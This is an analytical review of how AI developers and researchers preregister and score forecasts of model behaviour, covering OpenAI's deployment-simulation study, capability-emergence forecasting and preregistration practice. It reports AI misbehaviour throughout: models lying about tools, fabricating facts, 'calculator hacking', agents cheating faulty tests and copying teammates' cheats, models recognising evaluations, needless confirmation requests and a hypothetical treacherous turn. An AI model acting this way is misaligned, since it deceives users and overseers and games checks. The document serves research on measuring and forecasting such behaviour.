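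With only a few test cases, a lucky prediction can also be mistaken for a skilled one. If each of 13 teams had a one-in-ten chance of matching a measurement by luck, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. In the wind turbine comparison, one code, a full simulation of the airflow, clearly outperformed the rest. It could handle only the simplest cases, with the wind straight ahead, and each case took days to compute. Its author said that it had worked very well for this blade section but poorly for some others.

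## Registered predictions of AI model behaviour: what has been tried and found

In the engineering challenges, the organisers held the measurements and other people made the predictions. A company that forecasts the behaviour of its own new AI model both makes the predictions and holds the measurements, and outsiders usually lack the data to check its result. A dated plan at least shows what the company expected and how it intended to judge its forecast.

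The most developed attempt is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in ChatGPT. They registered the forecasts and scoring rules on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

1. The team picks random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, here GPT-5.2, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
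2. It discards the old model's reply and has the new model write one instead.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, checks the new replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies.

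The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The method's main advantage is that real conversations don't look like tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional evaluations.

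The forecasts leave out business accounts, direct access by programmers, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so a mistake it makes consistently would not show up as a forecasting error.

#### How the team scored its forecasts

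The plan specified two other prediction methods for comparison. The first was the naive baseline that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The second used OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts evaluation, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The team converted the evaluation's results into expected rates using the relationship between test results and real rates for three earlier models. They could do this for only nine kinds of harmful content.

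If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags a share θ of real replies, the forecast's penalty is

−[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)]

The penalty is smallest when p equals θ. It weights common behaviours heavily, so a twofold error raises it about a hundred times as much for a behaviour that is a hundred times as common.

The team compared two methods by averaging the difference in their penalties across the nine kinds of misbehaviour. If the methods were equally good, each difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. Nine differences have 512 possible combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations that favour the simulation at least as much as the observed one does.

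### What the team knew at each stage

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| 6 March | The team files its plan and first forecasts |
| 12–26 March | Users hold the roughly 700,000 conversations that will decide the outcome |
| 20 April | The team files new forecasts from a more realistic simulation |
| 21 April | The team first looks at the outcomes |
| Afterwards | The team finds and corrects two errors |

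Williams and colleagues describe the first plan as filed before release, but according to public dates it was filed a day after, on 6 March. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, is dated 5 March, and an online post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, gives the same release date. The plan's measurement window was to open seven days after release and opened on 12 March, which also implies a 5 March release. The discrepancy makes little difference to the test, because none of the conversations in the window had taken place when the plan was filed.

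The April forecasts have weaker protection because OpenAI had already held the conversations for more than three weeks. The amendment did not change the hypotheses, the window or the statistical tests, and Williams and colleagues say that nobody on the team inspected the outcomes before 21 April. They accurately call these forecasts outcome-blinded, but readers have to trust that nobody looked, as they do when social scientists register a plan for data they already hold.

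### The three registered hypotheses

The first hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the naive baseline, and the second that it would beat Challenging Prompts.

| Rival | Forecasts of 6 March | Forecasts of 20 April | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's rates | Better on 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better on 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better on 11 of 20, p = 0.66 |
| Challenging Prompts | Better on 7 of 9, p = 0.13 | Better on 8 of 9, p = 0.006 | Better on 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

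The simulation never convincingly beat the assumption that nothing would change. It beat Challenging Prompts only with the April forecasts, and the margin shrank when the team corrected a mistake in how it had calculated the Challenging Prompts rates. The team also corrected a typing error in the plan, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Both errors had made the simulation look better. The team disclosed them, which the audits of published papers found to be uncommon. Williams and colleagues say the final 0.047 should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

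The simulation failed to beat the naive baseline, but some of its forecasts were very good. Others were worse than no forecast. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
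| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. The miss on *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search, largely decided the comparison. Without that category, the penalty scores would have been nearly tied, because the other two results almost exactly cancel.

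OpenAI's public summary gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases it studied. For GPT-5.4, however, the published rates imply about the same median error for the naive baseline. Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5.

#### Looking for new kinds of misbehaviour

The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies. The threshold follows from the sample size. A behaviour that common should appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten new kinds, so the chance of missing any of them for lack of examples is at most 5%.

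The audit found none. However, the calculation assumes that the audit detects everything that occurs at least ten times, and there is little evidence that it does. Williams and colleagues cite one retrospective success, in which the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but that behaviour was fairly common.

A test of a related system is less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. OpenAI removed the description of each known kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to see whether it would still detect examples. Of the cases it had previously rated 3, the monitor still rated 95% at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3.

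### The 92% figure

The study's best-known result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, against 54% for Challenging Prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% as the share of "error trends" the method got right. This comparison was not one of the registered tests. It pools three releases, two of which the team analysed in retrospect, and counts only the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

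| Release | Simulation, all cases | Challenging Prompts, all cases | Simulation, large changes | Challenging Prompts, large changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, in retrospect | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.2, in retrospect | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5.4, outcome-blinded | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |

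For GPT-5.4, the two methods got the direction right equally often. The simulation did better on the large changes, but there were only four. Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong concern extremism, where no model failed any of the prompts and the team counted each tie as a wrong prediction.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates were closer than the naive baseline's in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Large changes matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much. The result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the baseline predicts no change and is therefore wrong by at least that factor in all of these cases.

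The simulation is probably better at predicting directions than rates because the team predicts a direction by comparing two simulated rates, one for each model, and a bias that affects both cancels out.

### Where the largest error came from

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would then reproduce the real rates, so any gap must come from the simulated environment and not from changes in what users ask. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

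They suspect the miss happened mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves real users, a problem they say they have since fixed. This explanation is plausible, especially for a behaviour that depends on a working web browser, but they proposed it after the miss. Only a new set of forecasts could show whether the fix works.

OpenAI has kept publishing such estimates. In the GPT-5.4 card, it estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. It expected fewer in practice because of its other safeguards. The later study counted 63. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated 56, but called the method "still experimental" and warned that its biases are sometimes significant.

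Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and call outside services. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of past responses. When a model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In September 2026, OpenAI used simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This was a comparison of two models under the same conditions, not a forecast of real use that could turn out wrong.

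### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with its newer models to test how much less accurate predictions would be than with private logs.

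For the three releases in the main study, estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could therefore tell common failures from rare ones, but could seldom tell whether the rate of a particular failure had doubled.

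Estimates from WildChat conversations had errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and people now use models for work that hardly existed when the conversations were collected. The estimates were only somewhat worse on average when the grader could not see the models' private reasoning, which companies usually hide from outsiders.

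Public data also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models by four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge them. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool developed at Anthropic, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models, although a second judge, also from OpenAI, gave nearly the same order. They also suggest that the rankings may agree because Petri's overall scores partly reflect ordinary faults instead of the rare, serious ones it is designed to find.

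None of the three registered hypotheses concerned WildChat. The validation also depends on real rates that only OpenAI can measure, so outsiders cannot tell whether WildChat would work as well for another company's models.

### Predicting when a small model will acquire an ability

Models sometimes acquire an ability abruptly during training, even though their overall performance improves smoothly. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when this would happen for *induction*, a simple form of copying. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "B".

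Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous word, and this component forms first. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points. The models acquired induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, typically 975 steps after the simpler component had passed a set strength. Ranking the runs by overall error worked equally well, but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

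Howe then froze a rule. When the component passes the threshold, predict that induction will appear between 825 and 1,125 steps later. Two blind tests applied it to new training runs:

- With a wider model and less repetition in the text, the prediction held in 10 of 10 runs. The registered pass mark was 7.
- With a different artificial language, it held in 9 of 10.

The rule was more fragile than these results suggest. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability, and so did halving the amount of text per step. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the warning came at a fairly constant 84% of the time to induction. The revised rule predicted that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step number of the warning. Howe froze this prediction too, and it held in all 5 runs at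 a new learning rate.

The third test was easier to pass. For a warning at step 5,000, the revised rule allows a range of 1,250 steps, about four times as wide as the original. A rule that was right only 60% of the time would pass all five runs about 8% of the time. In the revised rule's favour, induction appeared at 1.16 to 1.23 times the step of the warning in all five runs, close to the 1.19 typical of earlier runs.

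#### Trying to break the rule

A warning system must also avoid false alarms, so Howe trained models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The rule raised no false alarms on these models. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous word is useful even without induction, and predicted that the rule would fail there. It did, raising false alarms in all 10 runs where induction was impossible.

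A stricter rule, also fixed in advance, required the model to improve somewhat at copying at the same time, and it gave no false alarms in those 10 runs. Howe calls the false alarm rate "certified" based on 33 such runs in all, none of which gave a false alarm, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

Howe's list of failures is unusually complete. One early warning signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice in a different kind of small model. In a registered follow-up, it raised false alarms and proved to have been detecting mostly Howe's own changes to the training. Howe also registered a comparison that scored signals only on how well they ranked the runs, then found that it gave high scores to signals that came too late to be useful.

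Howe's models were far from frontier models. They were two-layer networks trained on artificial languages with a single gaming graphics card, and the study covered one ability whose forerunner was already known. For most abilities that worry safety researchers, nobody knows of a forerunner. A company also trains its largest model only once, so it has no set of 30 similar runs for learning the usual delay, and no matching runs in which the ability cannot appear. Howe found the same order of events in public models from three families, with at most about a billion parameters, but these models could not be used to test the timing of individual runs.

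### Preregistered experiments on existing agents

Researchers can also preregister experiments on models that are already available. Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore nearly always cheated.

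Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the design, sample size, main outcome and analysis, and predicted a range for each result. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This sequence of experiments shows how well preregistration can suit fast, inexpensive research. In the first team experiment, 33% of agents cheated before there was any teammate's work to see. Vaid registered a follow-up and traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. Gelman and Loken recommend exploring one set of data and then confirming the idea on fresh data, which took little effort to collect here.

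The follow-up also shows how much a result can depend on wording, which a single preregistered experiment would not reveal. Other results varied too:

- Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.
- In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents did.
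- A reviewing model rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat went on to cheat.

About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on a single model, so the large total is weaker evidence about other models than it seems. Vaid acknowledges planning the pooled analysis only after running the experiments. The plans are in Vaid's own project files and will become public only when a journal publishes the article, so readers cannot yet compare them with the results.

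Howe's plans are public, but they too are in the author's own repository rather than an independent registry. This is common for work on existing models. The plans for *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of arithmetic errors in several open models, are in its repository. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) tests a precise numerical prediction about networks of language models, and describes its dated files as "local records, not a third-party registry". Researchers who keep their own records in this way do report failures. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), which tests a small existing model, lists four registered predictions that failed.

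### Predictions about models that do not exist yet

Registered predictions about unreleased models are much rarer. Apart from OpenAI's study, the clearest example from 2025 or 2026 is *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026). Researchers who use language models to label data can adjust the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register the prompt and settings, then run the real analysis on the next suitable model to be released, since nobody can tune a prompt to a model that isn't available yet.

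They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate less on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. They counted a prompt and its settings as p-hacked if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day as the one when people ate less at least 53% of the time.

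A preregistration filed on 25 March 2026 with AsPredicted, an independent registry, listed 11 combinations of prompt and settings and set rules for which future models would qualify. The first model to qualify was Grok 4.20, released six days later. Of the seven results that had counted as p-hacked on the previous model, six did not carry over to Grok 4.20.

The timing is as clean as in any of these studies, since the researchers didn't control when the next model would appear or which company would release it. The result is weaker. Six of the seven cases came from the food diaries, with 100 pairs of days. A model that guessed at random would choose the second day at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. So if all the apparent p-hacking in that task were luck, about 69% of it would disappear with the next model. Across all the models tested, the actual figure was 73%. The experiment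 therefore gives little evidence about whether the method would stop a prompt that really pushes models towards an answer, which is what it is meant to do.

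## Which features carry over to predictions about frontier models

Each of the older practices depends on circumstances in its own science. A trial registry is useful partly because large trials are hard to run in secret, and a hidden signal box works because software can remove events from every plot. Only some of these circumstances hold for frontier models.

| Feature | What it relied on | Whether that holds for frontier models |
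|---|---|---|
| Dated public plan | The result did not exist yet, or the researchers could not see it | Yes for behaviour after release; no for tests a developer can run in private |
| Complete list of studies begun | Studies were expensive and hard to hide | Yes for public releases; no for experiments |
| Publication decided before the result | A journal made the decision, not the authors | Rarely, because developers publish their own results |
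| Answer hidden from the analyst | Nobody came to harm while the answer stayed hidden | Partly, because somebody has to watch a released model |
| Checks fixed before the reveal | The data could expose mistakes without giving away the answer | Yes, using the previous model |
| Several teams predicting one sealed outcome | An organiser gave every team the same information | Not yet, because only the developer has the model and the records |
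| Naive baseline | Earlier measurements of the same quantity | Yes, if the measure stays the same |

### Plans, lists and promises to publish

A dated plan is convincing when the outcome has not happened yet. Users' conversations with a new model meet this condition, because they do not exist before its release and anyone can look up the release date. A score on a fixed test does not meet it, because the developer can run the test privately on the finished model and then register the score as a prediction.

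A registry of every experiment on AI models is unrealistic because outsiders may not know that an experiment took place. Medical trials need patients, hospitals and ethics committees, so people outside the research team know about them, whereas an experiment on a model can take seconds and involve no one else. Public releases are much easier to count. If a company promised a forecast for every release, outsiders could list the releases and see which forecasts or outcomes were missing.

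However, the company also chooses which models to release, and Williams and colleagues suggest using the forecasts in that decision. This can make the forecast for the released model too optimistic. Suppose a company has five candidate versions that all misbehave in 40 of every 100,000 replies. It simulates 100,000 replies from each and releases the version with the lowest count. The counts vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 (the square root of 40), so the lowest of the five will average about 33. Users will still experience about 40 per 100,000, even though the simulation was unbiased. Selection inflates significant results from small studies in the same way. The company can avoid this by repeating the forecast for the chosen version with new conversations.

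A promise to publish has to come from someone other than a paper's authors. Academic conferences and journals could make it, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, report that AI venues do not require preregistration. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but such efforts attracted few submissions compared with the main conferences. Companies mostly report on their own models in their own documents. A company could commit to a reporting date, and outsiders would notice if it missed it. A legal duty to report would be stronger, but poor compliance with US rules on posting clinical trial results suggests that it would also need enforcement.

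### Hiding the outcome and checking the method

A physics collaboration can keep its result blinded for years because the delay harms nobody. A company that has released a model has to monitor it for harm from the first day, but it can still keep its forecasters away from the monitoring data, or have an outside custodian hold the sample that will determine whether the forecasts were right.

An independent evaluator could act as custodian if the company agreed not to block or delay publication. The outcome of a registered forecast is a number due on a fixed date, so the company could accept that condition without revealing much else.

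Checks fixed in advance carry over well. Galaxy survey teams test whether different parts of their data agree before they reveal the answer. A developer can check its method by simulating the previous model, whose real behaviour it already knows. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.2, it found harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 replies, while the real rate was 56.0. Its forecast for GPT-5.4 was also too low, at 36.5 against a real rate of 63.4. A check with a pass mark set in advance could expose such a gap before release, though it would miss an error that affects only the new model.

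### Rival forecasts and baselines

The organisers of the engineering challenges gave every team the same description of the test. With frontier models, outsiders cannot compete on equal terms because only the developer has both the unreleased model and recent conversations to test it on. Independent evaluators with early access could make rival forecasts, and other researchers could use public conversations, though these give less accurate estimates.

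Even forecasts by people without access to the model would be useful as a baseline. Chan (2024), in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, suggests comparing a developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. If the developer's predictions are worse, the developer probably does not understand how its test results carry over to new situations.

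The naive baseline is the easiest feature to adopt. For predictions of misbehaviour, the baseline is the previous model's rate, which OpenAI's simulation failed to beat. Benchmark scores have a much stronger baseline. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a program that infers a model's missing scores from its other scores and those of other models. In a test on 84 models with half of each model's scores hidden, the typical error was 7.6%, and it was below 15% for 74 of the models. A developer that has run twenty benchmarks and predicts its model's score on another should have to beat an estimate like this.

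Showing that a method beats its baseline takes a long time because there are few model releases. If two methods are equally good, the chance that a particular one wins on four releases in a row is about 6%, and on five in a row about 3%, so a method would need five straight wins to pass the usual 5% threshold. OpenAI's study covered four releases in about seven months. At that pace five more would take roughly a year, and the developer would probably change its method before then. OpenAI's statistical test treats 20 kinds of misbehaviour as independent, but one fault in the simulation can affect many of them, so counting them separately helps less than it seems to.

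### When the model changes or recognises the test

A drug's compound stays the same throughout a trial, but a company can alter a released model at any time, or change its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Williams and colleagues found that a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A forecast therefore has to specify the model version, the system prompt and the dates it covers.

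Language models, unlike wind turbines, can often recognise a test and may then behave differently. In tests designed to provoke scheming, GPT-5.2 referred to being evaluated in its written reasoning in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A forecaster could understand the model's behaviour in tests perfectly and still be wrong about its behaviour in use. Replaying real conversations mostly avoids this problem, but it only covers situations that users have already created.

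#### Predictions in the training data

Published predictions can end up in the training data of later models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI affects how models behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some of them, invented documents made up about 1% of the training text. They then asked each model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios.

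| Training text | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% |

These results show that text about AI can influence a model, but they are weak evidence that a pessimistic forecast would fulfil itself. The rise to 51% occurred only on questions for which the researchers had generated matching documents. Once every model had received the same further training, the one trained on documents about misbehaving AI made fewer unsafe choices than the ordinary one. The added documents also totalled about 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text), while a registered forecast is a few pages.

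A model is more likely to recognise a published test or find the forecast online. A forecast filed after a model's training ends cannot be in that model's training data, but it can enter its successors' data. If the test material has to stay secret, the developer can publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from the document, and release the document later. Anyone can then recalculate the code to confirm that the text has not changed.

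#### Outcomes nobody can observe

Preregistration needs an outcome to compare with the prediction. *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* gives the example of a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well until it has a real opportunity to act against people's interests. Nobody can safely give a model that opportunity to test a prediction. A developer could instead build up a good record of predicting behaviour it can measure, such as harassment or false claims, but it is unclear why that skill would carry over to predicting a treacherous turn.

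Very rare failures are also hard to predict because a simulation may not include any. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting the estimate for the uneven sample. But this does not help if the failure depends on an ability that no earlier model had.

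### Preregistering experiments on AI agents

Much research on AI behaviour studies existing models, and the main problem in that research is the number of choices open to the researcher. Vaccaro lists 31 such choices, including which version of a model to use, how much computation to allow it and whether to try again when it refuses to answer.

Her demonstration used nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which make 2,430 combinations. She measured anchoring on an index where 0 means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, meaning the anchor pushed estimates away from it, to above 1.

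A careful researcher would have somewhat less freedom than this total implies, because a good study would average over all five questions instead of reporting one. That leaves 486 combinations and probably a narrower range of results. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

She proposes a registration template that asks for:

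- the exact model version and settings, and the full text of every prompt;
- how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand;
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the treatment of refusals and malformed answers;
- the version and instructions of any language model that scores the answers;
- every variation in a planned robustness check, with a commitment to report them all.

The template also allows designs that depend on pilot results. For example, a researcher could register that she will switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

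#### Whether cheap experiments need a plan

For *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), Horton ran four economics experiments on GPT-3 for about $50 in total. Horton and two co-authors object that such cheap experiments need no preregistration. According to Vaccaro, they argue that high costs make preregistration worthwhile in traditional research. A later version of the 2023 paper compares trying prompts until one works to p-hacking. As remedies, it recommends publishing the code and repeating the experiment with many variations of the prompt, for instance by translating it into another language and back.

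Vaccaro sees the low cost as a reason for plans, and points out that researchers already register meta-analyses even though reanalysing published studies costs almost nothing. Published code lets others repeat the final experiment, but it doesn't show the versions that failed.

When a psychologist p-hacks a small sample, repeating the study with new participants will usually expose the false positive, because the result came from chance. But a misleading prompt can produce the same result every time, so rerunning the published code seems to confirm the result even though the prompt is misleading.

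Horton's other remedy, testing many wordings of a prompt, is stronger than Vaccaro's reply suggests. For about $100, a critic could test a hundred paraphrases and see whether a result depends on one wording. For experiments on public models, such checks may catch more errors than a preregistered plan would, as long as the researcher reports every variation. Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will run them, which is a good reason to require authors to do so. The checks cannot replace a preregistered plan for studying what happens after a release, because users' conversations with the model take place only once and only the company can see them.

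A researcher could also try hundreds of prompts in secret and register the one that worked. Vaccaro asks for this history in her template, but concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about it. Thomas and colleagues proposed running the registered analysis on the next model to be released, which gives better protection.

#### Lost discoveries

Compulsory plans could also discourage the unplanned exploration that has led to some important findings about AI. Vaccaro replies that researchers can still explore as long as they say so, and can then confirm a surprising result in a registered follow-up. This is a good answer when the follow-up costs a few dollars. But she also wants reviewers to treat unregistered work as exploratory or preliminary, and her reply doesn't address the concern that this could make that work harder to publish.

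If a company's plan lists only known faults, the company may miss others in a new model. The plan should therefore include an open-ended search, like OpenAI's audit, and allow the company to report anything it finds.

### Proposals for testing developers' predictions

Chan proposes testing how well developers can predict their own models' behavior. In one example, a developer that needs a regulator's permission to release a model submits the model's test results. The regulator designs new tests of the same kind and describes them to the developer in a supervised setting where the developer cannot run them. The developer then predicts whether the model will pass each test. If the predictions are poor, the regulator could demand more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

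Supervision and new tests would stop the developer from finding the answers privately. Scoring is harder. Chan treats accuracy near 50% on yes-or-no questions as a sign of poor understanding, but if the model passes 90% of the tests, anyone who always answers yes will be right 90% of the time. The control group's accuracy is a better standard. If half the correct answers are yes, the exam would also need about 150 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a developer with 60% accuracy from one who is guessing.

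Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, so a regulator might penalise underestimates more heavily. Chan notes that developers would then have an incentive to overestimate, and suggests grading their reasoning as well. Chan also acknowledges that running more tests and skipping the predictions may be simpler.

*Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* proposes a stricter rule that would require developers to predict a model's outputs on new prompts to within a set tolerance, possibly at regular points during training. Each attempt would use different prompts so that developers could not practice on them beforehand.

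Readers also need to be able to find the plan behind a reported score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system that collects about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Its framework for good reporting includes preregistration, held-out data and checks for test material in the training data. But the system draws mainly on published documents, so it leaves commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems. Linking each score to its dated plan would let readers find those commitments.

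Their data also show how rarely anyone checks a developer's figures. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in 52% of cases.

### A registered prediction for an imagined model

Suppose a company is about to replace Model A with Model B in its public chatbot. It wants to predict how often Model B will falsely claim to have finished a task. During Model A's last four weeks, an automated grader flagged this in 40 of every 100,000 replies. The company replays recent conversations, using Model B to generate the replies, and gets a rate of 60 per 100,000. It registers the following plan the day before release.

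| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model B, with its exact version and system prompt |
| Measure | Flagged replies per 100,000, using the same version of the grader and the same instructions throughout |
| Forecast | 60, with a 90% range of 35 to 100 |
| Baseline | 40, Model A's rate |
| Check before filing | A simulation of Model A must give a rate between 27 and 60, within a factor of 1.5 of its real rate |
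| Sealed data | An outside custodian draws and grades 500,000 random replies from days 8 to 21 after release |
| Amendments | The company may file a new forecast until day 7, but the custodian scores the original too |
| Reporting | The custodian publishes the result by day 60, whatever it is |

The custodian works on the company's own systems, so private conversations stay there. The forecasters see nothing from the sealed sample until the custodian has finished.

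The plan also has to define what counts as beating the baseline. In proportional terms, the midpoint between 40 and 60 is √(40 × 60), or about 49. A rate of 49 per 100,000 means 245 flagged replies in the sample, and chance would typically change that number by about 16, or 3 per 100,000. The plan allows two standard errors on either side of the midpoint, so the forecast wins if the real rate is above 55, the baseline wins if it is below 43, and anything in between is a draw. A real rate of 52 would be a draw, even though the forecast was closer.

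Suppose that on day 12 the company's safety staff notice many false claims and change the system prompt. They should not wait for the forecasting test to finish. The plan states that if the prompt changes, the custodian will score only the earlier replies. About 143,000 replies remain, which widens the range for a draw to between 37 and 61. The change protects users, but the company will probably learn less about its forecasting method.

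If the company finds an error in its calculations after the reveal, it publishes the original and corrected results side by side. If it cancels Model B, the custodian publishes the forecast anyway and records that there was no outcome. Otherwise, cancelling a model could keep the worst forecasts from being published.

The custodian checks the grader by asking people to read 200 flagged replies from each model without telling them which model wrote which. If many more of Model B's flags are false alarms, part of the apparent increase came from the grader. People would also have to read unflagged replies to estimate how many false claims the grader misses, and because the behaviour is so rare, they might read thousands before finding one.
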